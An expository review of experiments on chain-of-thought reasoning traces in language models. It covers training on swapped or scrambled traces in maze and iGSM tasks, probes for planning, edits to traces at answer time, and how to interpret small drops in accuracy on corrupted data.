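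Weaker models gained less. Llama-3.1-8B solved under 10% of the OlympiadBench problems even with eight attempts, and fine-tuning on correct traces hardly improved it. We would expect this if the traces mostly draw out existing ability. The Countdown results also fit this explanation, since the models were poor at the task to begin with and wrong-answer traces were much less useful than correct ones.

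These results suggest that training mostly drew out skills the models already had, rather than teaching new ones, in most of the mathematics experiments. A model that can already multiply loses little from training on a trace with a wrong product, because it can learn the method from the trace and do the arithmetic itself. There is much less evidence that a model can acquire a skill it lacks from steps that get that skill wrong. Pretraining makes this hard to test, because nobody knows exactly which skills a model already has. Researchers can avoid this problem by training models from scratch, and Valmeekam and colleagues found that even some models trained this way learned well from swapped traces.

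## What do models trained from scratch learn from scrambled or mismatched steps?

A model trained from scratch learns only from the experiment's training data. The problems in the experiments below also have a formal structure, so a program can check every step of a trace.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, wanted a model that could not already have seen GSM8K's problems with only the numbers changed. GSM8K has too few problems to train a model from scratch, so they wrote a program that generates word problems. For problems with 15 operations, the program can produce at least 7 billion solution patterns, not counting differences in names and numbers. Their model had about 100 million weights, so it couldn't have memorised them all, and they kept some patterns out of training for the test.

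Checking the steps makes it possible to separate three properties of a trace that are easy to confuse.

- A trace is useful if the model answers more accurately with it than without it.
- It is valid if every step is correct for the problem it accompanies.
- It is faithful if it reflects the computation that actually produced the answer.

A model might work out an answer internally and then write a correct derivation it did not need. That trace would be valid, but neither useful nor faithful. If a model makes a mistake, writes it down and carries it through to a wrong answer, the trace may be faithful but is not valid. The experiments below measure usefulness and validity, but not faithfulness.

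### Finding a way through a maze

Valmeekam and colleagues trained models on 30 × 30 mazes. The model receives the start, the goal and the positions of the walls, and has to write a path to the goal, though not necessarily the shortest one. They generated the main training set with Wilson's algorithm, which makes mazes without loops.

The traces record searches by A*, a standard search method. A* scores each cell it reaches by adding together the number of steps taken from the start and an estimate of the number remaining. The estimate here is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* always continues from the cell with the lowest score. Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal is at (2, 5).

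1. The neighbouring cell (1, 4) is 1 step from the start and at least 1 + 1 = 2 steps from the goal, so its total is 3.
2. The neighbouring cell (0, 3) is also 1 step from the start but at least 2 + 2 = 4 from the goal, so its total is 5.
3. A* continues from (1, 4) and goes back to (0, 3) only if the other route turns out to be blocked or too long.

The trace has a "create" line for each cell that A* adds to its list of candidates and a "close" line for each cell it continues from. A checking program replays these lines and rejects the trace at the first illegal step, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that was never on the list. It also rejects the trace if the model's final path differs from the one the search found.

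Valmeekam and colleagues used the architecture of a small Qwen2.5 model with random weights and a vocabulary reduced to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million weights. They trained separate copies on 500,000 mazes with solutions alone, with correct traces, or with swapped traces, each describing the search of a different maze. They tested every copy on 1,000 mazes of each of five kinds.

| Test mazes | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces | Retained share |
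|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% | 105% |
| Kruskal (no loops, many short dead ends) | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% | 102% |
| Depth-first (no loops, long corridors) | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% | 97% |
| Drunkard's walk (caves with loops) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% | None |
| Random walls (with loops) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | None |

Wherever correct traces helped, swapped traces helped about as much. The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. Its first error was closing a cell that was not on the list in 59% of cases and entering a wall in 31%, as one would expect if it were describing the search of a different maze.

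The 3.4-point lead for swapped traces on Wilson mazes is about as large as chance could produce with 1,000 mazes, and each figure comes from a single training run. The safer conclusion is that swapped traces were no worse, rather than that they were better.

The difference was much larger when Valmeekam and colleagues trained new models on mazes with random walls. On mazes of that kind, the model trained on correct traces solved 56.2% and the model trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%. With a different random seed the scores were 64.9% and 86.8%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But they report no model trained on these mazes without traces, so it is unclear whether the swapped traces improved performance or the correct ones reduced it.

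Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped only some of the traces, in a smaller set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy was 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. With every trace swapped, it rose again and matched or exceeded the accuracy with correct traces. This rise is hard to explain if swapping only dilutes useful lessons, because accuracy should then keep falling. The researchers conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. A mixture may be harder to learn because the model must learn both to search the given maze and to describe an unrelated one, and nothing in the problem indicates which is coming. However, the dip is shallow, and they trained only one model at each level of swapping.

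Reinforcement learning with correct rewards raised accuracy without making the traces more valid. On Wilson mazes, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6% for the model trained on correct traces and from 83.3% to 99.5% for the model trained on swapped traces, which still wrote no valid traces. For the model trained on correct traces of random-wall mazes, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81% to 43%.

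A test on a pretrained model gave a different result. Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 50,000 Wilson mazes, solved 99.7% of such mazes after training on solutions alone, which left almost no room for traces to help. On the depth-first mazes, it solved 78.2% after training on solutions alone, 99.3% with correct traces and 76.6% with swapped ones. Valmeekam and colleagues consider these results largely consistent with their others, but on the depth-first mazes swapped traces produced none of the improvement that correct traces did.

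### Word problems with checkable steps

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) repeats the swap on iGSM, the word problems that Ye and colleagues designed. Its running example consists of four facts, reworded here, and the question of how many organs there are in each salt marsh.

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is a part of the intestine).
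- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.

All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. This keeps the numbers small. The correct trace has five steps.

1. Ilea per manatee: 18.
2. Manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21.
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16.
5. Organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14.

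The walruses are irrelevant. No sentence gives the number of organs per manatee, so the model has to know that ilea and salivary glands are both organs.

The checking program tests whether the trace defines every quantity before using it, whether each step uses exactly the quantities it should, whether the arithmetic is right, and whether the last step gives the quantity asked for. If step 4 added the number of manatees per marsh instead of the number of salivary glands, the result would still be 16, because both numbers are 21, but the trace would be invalid. The program does not check how a step combines its quantities, so a trace can occasionally pass and still end in a wrong answer.

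Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million weights on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23. Besides swapping traces, they scrambled the beginning of each trace. They shuffled together all the tokens in the first 10%, 30% or more of its sentences and left the rest intact. The model trained without traces is the floor for the retained share.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 | Retained share at 15 |
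|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% | 100% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% | 100% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% | 68% |
| 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% | 25% |
| 75% shuffled | 83.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | None |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% | 0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% | None |

Scores near 15% mean very little here. About 15% of the problems have the answer 0, because anything multiplied by zero is zero, so a model that always answered 0 would score about 15%.

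Training on swapped traces, which all came from other problems, was worse than training without traces. The model trained without traces solved 84.6% of problems with 8 operations and 58.2% of those with 10, while the swapped model solved 66.4% and 36.6%. The swapped model's overall score of 81.7% is a poor measure of what the traces contributed, because nearly half of the test problems need four operations or fewer, and the model trained without traces solved all of those. In the Wilson mazes, by contrast, swapped traces retained 105% of the gain from correct traces.

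The scrambled traces helped the model even though they were never valid. The model trained with 30% of the sentences shuffled solved three times as many 15-operation problems as the model trained without traces. The model trained with 10% shuffled matched the clean model at every level. Its small leads are well within the noise, since two clean models trained the same way differed by more than 10 points at 23 operations.

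Finding no valid traces means less here than in the mazes, because a scrambled block at the start makes a trace invalid by definition. The sentences after the block are well formed and often correct. In one example from the 30% model, the later steps take the values 13 and 22 from the scrambled block, and both are correct. In another, the model takes 5 where the correct value is 19, which leads to a wrong answer. The block evidently contains results that the later steps use, even though a reader can't follow it.

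The model may also be able to work out the scrambled steps internally. The 10% setting usually affected only a sentence or two, and a model that can solve four-operation problems with no trace can presumably compute one or two quantities without writing them out. Matching the clean model in this setting is therefore limited evidence that correct steps are unnecessary.

The models trained with 75% shuffled scored very low for a different reason. On the longer problems, they mostly failed to stop writing and so never gave an answer.

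### Why did swapped traces help only in the mazes?

Nobody has tested an explanation of this difference directly, but there are several candidates.

One possible explanation is that the extra tokens let the network do more computation, regardless of what they mean. In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) proved that meaningless filler can do this for transformers, the type of network behind these models. In their construction, each filler token stands for one gate or wire of a logic circuit, and two layers of the network carry out one layer of the circuit. More filler allows more operations in parallel, but the number of operations in sequence still depends on the number of layers. In their experiments, two-layer transformers learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones when they had filler, and apparently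 could not without it.

Most steps in a long iGSM problem need the result of an earlier step, so filler should help little. A maze search may be easier to split into parts that a network can process in parallel, but no one has shown this for these mazes. The theorem also concerns filler added to the input, whereas these models write their own traces one token at a time. Neither team ran the obvious test of replacing the swapped traces with rows of dots of the same length.

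The length of the traces may matter too. Many of the A* traces run to thousands of tokens, while in Ye and colleagues' original training a whole iGSM problem and its solution fitted into 768 tokens. Puduppully and colleagues also tried matching each swapped trace to the correct one in number of operations, and accuracy at 15 operations was no better, at 19.2%. This rules out a length mismatch within iGSM as the cause of the low accuracy, but even the matched traces were far shorter than the maze traces. The model trained on swapped traces may not have written much filler anyway. In two printed examples, one about shark bones and the other about newts, it wrote almost the same three sentences about canned peas and canned broth.

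A model may also learn about the grid from another maze's trace. All the mazes share one grid, so any A* trace shows which cells are neighbours and how to measure the distance between them. By contrast, a trace from another iGSM problem mostly concerns quantities that do not appear in the current one. Randomly renaming the cells in every swapped trace would test this explanation, because the traces would keep their form but no longer describe the same grid.

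Alternatively, the maze models may have done unusually poorly without traces because of how they were trained. In *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024), Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on 100,000 mazes without traces. On 30 × 30 depth-first mazes, a model trained to predict the next token solved 18.8%, while a model of the same size trained to fill in gaps anywhere along the path solved 93.8%. In ordinary next-token training, the model is always given the correct path so far, which makes the next step obvious in a corridor. It can therefore score well on most steps without learning to choose the right direction at a junction.

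So a transformer may be able to solve these mazes without written steps, despite the low score without traces. Any change that improves training might close much of the gap, and swapped traces could be one such change. The amount of data may also have contributed, since the maze models trained on 500,000 different mazes and the iGSM models on about 51 million freshly generated problems. Training maze models without traces on far more mazes, or combining swapped traces with the gap-filling method, would show how much of the difference comes from training.

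Puduppully and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar mazes change the layout of a grid of fixed size, while harder iGSM problems need more steps in succession. This could explain why swapped traces fail on long problems, but not why they did worse than no traces on problems with only 8 operations. At 15 operations, correct traces added 74 points and swapped traces added none, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain why swapped traces failed to help.

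### Does the model plan its solution?

Ye and colleagues had used iGSM to argue that models learn to reason. Their models solved 99% of problems of familiar length and most problems with several more operations than any in training. The models also almost never computed a quantity that the answer didn't need. Since a model can't go back and delete a step, Ye and colleagues inferred that it plans before it writes.

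They looked for the plan inside the network with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a model's internal activity. Before the model wrote its first step, a probe could predict whether the answer depended on a given quantity. Its accuracy was 99.8% on problems with 15 operations and 94.7% on problems with 23. Probes on an untrained network did worse, so the information came largely from the model's training. Another probe showed that the model had computed which quantities depend on which before it processed the question.

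Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, accepts that the solutions are minimal and finds this interesting, but rejects most of the wider claims. Davis argues that the longer test problems differ from the training problems only in the number of sentences, and that all the sentences follow the same few templates. Davis also argues that the probe for needed quantities adds nothing, because a model could not reliably write the shortest solution without first identifying which quantities it needs. These objections limit what iGSM can show about ordinary word problems, but they leave open whether this model plans.

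Puduppully and colleagues questioned whether minimal solutions, which compute only the quantities needed, are evidence of planning. Every training trace was minimal, so the model might only be imitating a style. When they trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its own traces at 15 operations were minimal, compared with 99.9% for the clean model. This shows that the style comes from the data. However, a model can't write a minimal solution to a new problem unless it can tell which quantities are needed, so the result is not evidence against planning.

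Their other test is more informative. In training, the answer to every question is the last quantity in the chain, the one that no other quantity depends on. A model could therefore produce minimal solutions by always working towards the end of the chain, without using the question to select the necessary steps. To check for this, the researchers kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. In the manatee problem, they might ask for the number of salivary glands per manatee, which makes the last two steps unnecessary.

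Among correctly answered problems generated with 20 operations, the share of traces with an unnecessary step rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. For problems with more irrelevant sentences, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the extra steps belonged to the chain for the original question, far more than the 18% to 28% expected if they had been drawn at random from the unnecessary steps available.

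Puduppully and colleagues conclude that minimal solutions in iGSM come from how the questions are posed. The evidence supports a bias towards the kind of question seen in training, but more than 90% of the correct traces stayed minimal even for a kind of question absent from training. A model that used the question only to stop once it happened to reach the right quantity would probably have added unnecessary steps much more often.

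Ye and colleagues had run the same test and interpreted the extra steps as planning errors. In one set of re-asked problems, their model computed 332 unneeded quantities. The probe had correctly classified only 105 of these as unneeded, although its accuracy over all quantities was 93%. Most of the extra steps therefore matched a mistake already present in the network before it began to write. Both teams' results fit a model that selects the quantities it needs, but with a bias learned from its training questions. Puduppully and colleagues did not repeat the probes, and a probe can show that information is present but not that the model uses it.

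### Right answers with invalid traces

A model trained only on valid traces does not always write valid traces itself. Puduppully and colleagues compared the clean model's answers with its traces on 4,096 problems at each level. The last three rows of the table are calculated from their counts.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
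| Right answers with an invalid trace | 20 (0.5%) | 256 (7.5%) | 750 (31.6%) |
| All invalid traces | 49 | 810 | 2,361 |
| Invalid traces that end in a right answer | 41% | 32% | 32% |
| Valid traces that end in a right answer | 99.5% | 96% | 94% |

The lower rows suggest that the figure rose from 0.5% to 31.6% because the model made many more mistakes on the harder problems, and a roughly constant share of them did not prevent a right answer. At both 20 and 23 operations, about a third of the invalid traces ended in a right answer. A valid trace remained a good sign that the answer was right. This explanation is simpler than the paper's, which is that answers and traces become less closely linked on harder problems.

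Harmless mistakes are probably more common in iGSM than in ordinary mathematics. On problems with 23 operations, 377 of the 750 invalid traces used a wrong quantity in some step. In 234 of these, the wrong quantity had the same value as the right one or gave the same result, and in 119 the model later multiplied the error by zero. In one problem, the model had to add 7 to the number of an owl's organs. It added 7 to the number of the owl's cells instead, but both numbers were 0.

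Such errors are hard to spot without working through the problem. Just over half of the 750 traces passed every check of the trace alone and failed only when the program compared them with the problem.

Puduppully and colleagues' 31.6% also depends on how good their model is. At 23 operations, it gave a right answer with a valid trace on 39.7% of problems, while Ye and colleagues reported 76.8% for their model. Even if Ye and colleagues' model had answered every remaining problem correctly with an invalid trace, only 23% of its right answers would have had invalid traces. Doubling the training of Puduppully and colleagues' model lowered the 31.6% only slightly, to 29%.

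The maze models showed the same tendency. Valmeekam and colleagues trained one on 50,000 mazes whose correct A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 88% of its correct solutions had a valid trace. On mazes that needed traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, those figures fell to 16.2% and 52%.

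## What happens when the reasoning a model reads at answer time is altered?

Researchers can also leave the training unchanged and alter the trace that a trained model reads before it answers, to test whether the trace influences the answer. The procedure has four steps.

1. The model writes a trace for a problem, or the researchers take a worked solution from a dataset.
2. The researchers put an error into the trace, cut it short, or replace it with filler such as rows of dots.
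3. The model either answers at once or continues the reasoning from the edit and then answers.
4. The researchers compare the answer with the one that followed the intact trace, or with the correct answer.

The choice in step 3 matters a good deal because a model allowed to continue can redo the calculation or start again from the question.

### The original experiments

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced most of these edits. The researchers tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model continued from there and got 6%. That wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly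 closer.

The table shows four of the eight tasks. The last two columns give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the points where the researchers cut the trace or inserted a mistake.

| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
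| HellaSwag (how a description continues) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On LogiQA, the trace often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy. The last column probably overstates the effect of the mistakes, because the model regenerated the rest of the trace and might sometimes have reached a different answer even without them.

Replacing the trace with dots gave no better accuracy than having no trace. Rewording the trace made little difference. Lanham and colleagues reworded only the earlier part, because the model almost always stated its answer near the end of the trace and would have repeated that answer.

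Larger models relied on their traces less. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. In a separate test on addition, traces also mattered less when the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a capable model can often predict the answer before it writes any reasoning.

*The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) supports this with the same exam questions in eight languages. On knowledge questions, changing one word of the trace to its opposite affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba, a language with far less text for models to learn from. There was no such trend on mathematics and logic questions, which a model has to work out in any language. The Yoruba figure is less certain because only 35% of responses in Yoruba were valid, compared with 97% in English.

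### When do models recover?

Newer models that reason at length before answering recover from most edits. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted nine open models at five points in their own traces, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They made seven kinds of edit:

- a correct next step written by another model
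- a rewording of the whole trace up to that point
- random characters
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong step
- a false mathematical fact
- the opening of a trace about an unrelated topic

The models continued from each edit eight times, and the main measure was how often at least five of the eight continuations ended in the right answer. Most models came close to 100% for most edits. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. The researchers inserted the false claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem.

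In a further test on logic problems, eight of the nine models scored 94% to 99.8% after a single wrong step, and the smallest scored 63%. After five wrong steps, the eight scored 85% to 99% and the smallest 46%. The researchers had kept only problems that all nine models could solve, so accuracy may be lower on problems near the limit of a model's ability.

Early edits did more harm than late ones. This may be because an early error affects more of the reasoning, or because a trace that is 90% complete already contains the answer.

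Rewording caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, even though a checking model judged that 92% to 98% of a sample of reworded traces were equivalent to the originals. Von Recum and colleagues link the loss to expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check", which appeared in 15% of sentences in ordinary traces but 8% of sentences that followed a rewording. Rewording early in the trace also shortened it by about 60% for most of the models examined. The comparison with the other edits is uneven because rewording changed everything up to the point of the edit, while the others changed or added only one step.

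Adding the word "Wait" after an edit tests more directly whether doubt helps. It raised the recovery rate on logic problems by 20.5 points when the edit was an unrelated opening early in the trace, but by less than one point when the edit was a wrong step. Doubt therefore seems to help a model return to its topic more than it helps the model find a mistake.

Recovery can also make traces much longer. The Wikipedia paragraph increased their length by more than 200% on average, not counting the paragraph itself. Two models account for much of this, with increases of over 600%, while the other seven ranged from 53% to 167%. One of the two, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, also wrote traces about five times as long after a correct step from another model, so much of its increase must have come from the interruption rather than the irrelevant text.

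Models that continue someone else's solution make more mistakes. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of worked GSM8K solutions, with 100 problems for each of five kinds of edit.

| Edit | Average change in accuracy | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | −18.0 points | −58 |
| Changed units, such as seconds for minutes | −8.6 | −33 |
| A false equation attributed to the problem's author | −2.8 | −17 |
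| Missing steps | −2.2 | −15 |
| Irrelevant extra remarks | −0.4 | −6 |

Model size helped most when the altered reasoning contained wrong arithmetic. Ministral 3B's accuracy fell from 80% to 22%, GPT-4o mini's from 98% to 73%, and GPT-5.2's from 99% to 92%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's didn't fall. The results for changed units are harder to interpret. The altered steps were still true, and many questions didn't specify the answer's unit, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct quantities.

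The effect of an altered step also depends on how hard the problem is. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) changed one step in traces that had led Gemma-2-9B to a right answer, removed everything after it, and had the model continue. When they altered numbers, 3.9% of the continuations on GSM8K ended in a wrong answer, compared with 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. For errors written in words, they report that 41% ended in a wrong answer across BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. That figure is probably too high, because the scoring program rejected some correct answers. In a random sample, human checkers put the rate at 24%, compared with 44% under the original labels.

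### What if the trace ends with the answer?

Many worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) argues that tests on such traces mostly measure where that line is. Garcia gave models complete traces from GSM8K and asked for the answer. To corrupt part of a trace, Garcia changed every step in that part, for example by swapping plus for minus or raising numbers by one. Garcia then repeated the test with the answer line replaced by a sentence that contained no answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B.

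| Corrupted part | Accuracy with answer line | Accuracy without answer line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| First third | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| Middle third | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Final third | 21.0% | 92.0% |

The final steps look like the only ones that matter when the answer line is in place, largely because corrupting the final third also corrupts that line. Without the line, the loss shrank from 76 points to 4, about 19-fold. The paper's *p*-value of 0.022 applies to the remaining 4-point loss, not to the ratio. The 95% interval for that loss runs from about 1 to 7 points, so the reduction is large but could be anything from about 11-fold to 90-fold.

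The model answered only 6% of questions correctly from the question alone, so it got nearly all its correct answers from the trace. Yet without the answer line, corrupting any one third of the trace lowered accuracy by at most about 6 points. The small drops in the table don't show that the model ignored the steps. Probably either the traces contained the necessary information in more than one place or the model corrected some of the errors.

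Larger models showed a similar pattern. Corrupting the final third of the trace lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy by 17 points with the answer line and by 2 points without it. For Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the line lowered accuracy even on intact traces, from 61% to 27%, which makes the full comparison unreliable. On the 76 problems that this model solved from intact traces both with and without the line, corruption lowered accuracy by 97 points with the line and by 11 points without it.

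Garcia also varied the steps and the answer line separately, with 300 problems in each condition. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B gave the correct answer.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

The steps made almost no difference when the answer line was correct. When it was wrong, correct steps raised accuracy from 2% to 40%, so the model used the steps some of the time.

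Garcia's conflicting-answer prompts, which pair correct steps with a wrong answer line, test which of the two a model follows. In a larger test, Qwen2.5-3B gave the wrong answer from the line 63% of the time, Mistral-7B 98% and Qwen2.5-7B 100%. The rate was lower for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, at 30%, and for Qwen2.5-32B, at 1%. The position of the wrong answer also mattered. In another version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B followed the wrong answer 59% of the time when it came last and 2% of the time when it came before the question.

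Following the last line isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning, since a person handed a finished solution and asked for the answer might also just read out the last line. Garcia mentions this possibility, but found that a version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction training followed the wrong line 90% of the time, so instruction training can't be the main cause.

The model did depend on the steps when it wrote its own trace. Garcia stopped Qwen2.5-3B at different points and asked for its answer, which was right 1.5% of the time before the first step, 14% after two steps, and 56% after the full trace. A model can therefore need the steps to find an answer and still copy the answer when given a finished trace.

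The evidence doesn't fully support Garcia's broadest claim, that corruption does the most harm wherever the answer is written. In 60 artificial problems without an answer line, the early steps defined the quantities and no step stated the answer. Corrupting the first third lowered Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, so the model seems to have calculated from the values it was given.

To avoid misreading such tests, Garcia proposes three checks.

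- **Question-only control:** Ask for the answer without any trace. If accuracy is about as high as with the trace, the model may not need the trace, and its resistance to damage says little about how it uses one.
- **Description of the format:** Report where the traces state the final answer, and repeat the test with that statement removed.
- **Sweep over all positions:** Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately. A test of the end alone can't distinguish a model that needs the last calculation from one that reads the last line.

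The question-only control should let the model write as much as the main test does. A model that can keep writing after the edit can use that space to solve the problem from scratch, so comparing it with one that must answer immediately would exaggerate how much it needs the trace.

Garcia presents the first comparison as a rerun of Lanham and colleagues' method. But when Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake, the model itself wrote everything after it, so the original answer line was gone. The confound is more serious for studies that corrupt a finished trace and then ask for the answer.

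### Ignored or repaired?

If the answer stays the same after an error is inserted into the trace, the model may have ignored the trace, or it may have noticed the error and repaired it. The test is also informative only if following the error would have changed the answer. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) checked this by hand for every error they inserted into solutions to mathematics problems.

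An explicit correction is the clearest sign of repair. In one of Aravindan and Kejriwal's examples, the edited trace gave 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo and used 33. Mistral Large also used 33, but without mentioning the mistake. Such silent recoveries are hard to classify. When Jia and Mu asked a language model to sort the continuations that had recovered, it labelled between 4% and 89% of them as having ignored the error, depending on the wording of its instructions.

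A model that doesn't mention an error may still have detected it. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026), a probe of models' internal activity distinguished correct reasoning traces from incorrect ones very well. The models nevertheless rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. These were the models' own errors, but the same could be true of inserted ones.

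Varying the error is a better way to tell whether a model ignored the trace or read it and silently corrected the error. Yee and colleagues raised a number by either 1 or 101, and all three of their models recovered more often from the larger error. A model that ignored the trace would recover equally often from both. For Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, the additional recoveries were mostly silent, so at least some silent recoveries depended on reading the trace. GPT-4 also recovered most often when the correct number appeared earlier in the text, and least often when the wrong number had been repeated. A model is more likely to have ignored the trace if the size and kind of error make no difference and it gives the same answer without any trace.

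### Calculated or copied?

If the answer changes, the model may have reasoned from the altered trace or copied an answer out of it. The new answer can show which, provided the two would lead to different numbers. In another of Aravindan and Kejriwal's problems, Mark has 14 buttons, receives three times as many, and then gives away half. The edited trace gives 42 + 14 as 54 instead of 56. Suppose the researchers had also added the line "The answer is 30". Reasoning from the altered sum would then give 27, half of 54, while copying the added line would give 30.

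| Model's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 28 | It ignored the false total or repaired it |
| 27 | It calculated from the false total |
| 30 | It copied the answer line |
| Another number | The edit disrupted its reasoning in some other way |

In the actual experiment, which had no such line, GPT-4o mini answered 27. That number appeared nowhere in the edited trace, so the model must have halved 54.

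Ministral 8B gave an answer of the last kind to a problem about someone who does 30 squats and adds 5 more each day. The researchers left the correct steps in place and added that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. The model treated the daily increase as itself growing by 5, and answered 60 instead of 45. It did not copy the 4 or use it in a calculation.

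## If accuracy barely falls, what could explain it?

When a model keeps most of its accuracy on damaged data, researchers often conclude that it was relying on artefacts. The full argument is as follows.

1. The corruption removed information that anyone reasoning towards the answer would need, and nothing left in the data can replace it.
2. A model that learns or answers by reasoning would therefore lose much of its accuracy.
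3. On problems that need the information, accuracy barely fell.
4. If reasoning did not keep accuracy up, artefacts did.
5. The model therefore relies on artefacts.

The conclusion is only as good as the premises, and most of the other explanations for a small drop contradict one of them.

| What could explain the small drop | Premise it contradicts |
|---|---|
| Artefacts survived the corruption | None |
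| The missing information could be inferred from the rest | 1 |
| The corruption left some of the information in place | 1 |
| The model had the ability from pretraining | 2 |
| The model learned a format or a length | 4 |
| The damage acted as useful noise in training | 2 |
| Easy problems dominated the average | 3 |
| The comparison used the wrong floor | 3 |

### Surviving artefacts

The usual conclusion, that the model relies on artefacts, is sometimes right. Deleting the nouns from MNLI, for example, leaves "no" and "not" in place, and both are more common in contradictions. Researchers can check whether such a cue could produce the score by training a model on the cue alone. But to find out whether the model being tested uses the cue on ordinary problems, they need to change it in intact problems without changing the right answer.

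A check that takes less work is to compare intact and damaged problems again after letting the model reason. On SuperGPQA's graduate-level questions, Balepur and colleagues found that a few models scored about as well from the answer options alone as they did with the questions. The gap between the two scores widened noticeably when the models reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, they had probably been using cues in the options in both conditions, but they could do better when they had the question and could reason about it.

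### Redundant information

Language often gives the same information more than once. In "The dog chewed the bone", the word order shows which one did the chewing, but so do the words alone, since bones don't chew. If a corruption removes only the word order, a reader can still legitimately infer that the dog did the chewing.

Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, measured how often people can tell who did what to whom from the words' meanings alone. They took clauses from real English and Russian texts, reduced each to a verb and two nouns without grammatical endings, and put the nouns in random order. English speakers correctly identified the subject about 89% of the time, and Russian speakers about 87%.

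The researchers conclude that grammar is necessary in at most 10% to 15% of such clauses. The share may be higher, because some right answers were probably lucky guesses. If people guess between the two nouns whenever the words alone don't determine the answer, an error rate of 11% means that they guessed in 22% of cases. Longer sentences have more relations to work out, but they also give context that these people lacked.

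A language model can use the same redundancy. In *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) trained a model to put shuffled sentences back in order. It succeeded 94.8% of the time on sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where only one order makes sense, but 50.6% of the time on sentences like "Sam beats John", where either man could have won.

On BoolQ's yes/no questions and on COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, RoBERTa was more likely to keep its answer on a shuffled sentence when the original order was easier to recover. On film reviews (SST-2) and pairs of news sentences (MRPC), it nearly always kept its answer.

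To check for redundancy, researchers can sort the damaged problems by how well a person or a program can restore what is missing. A model that infers the missing information should do worse on problems that can't be restored, while a model that uses surviving cues should do about equally well on both groups. Those cues need not be artefacts, though, since a word like "awful" is good evidence that a review is negative wherever it appears in the sentence.

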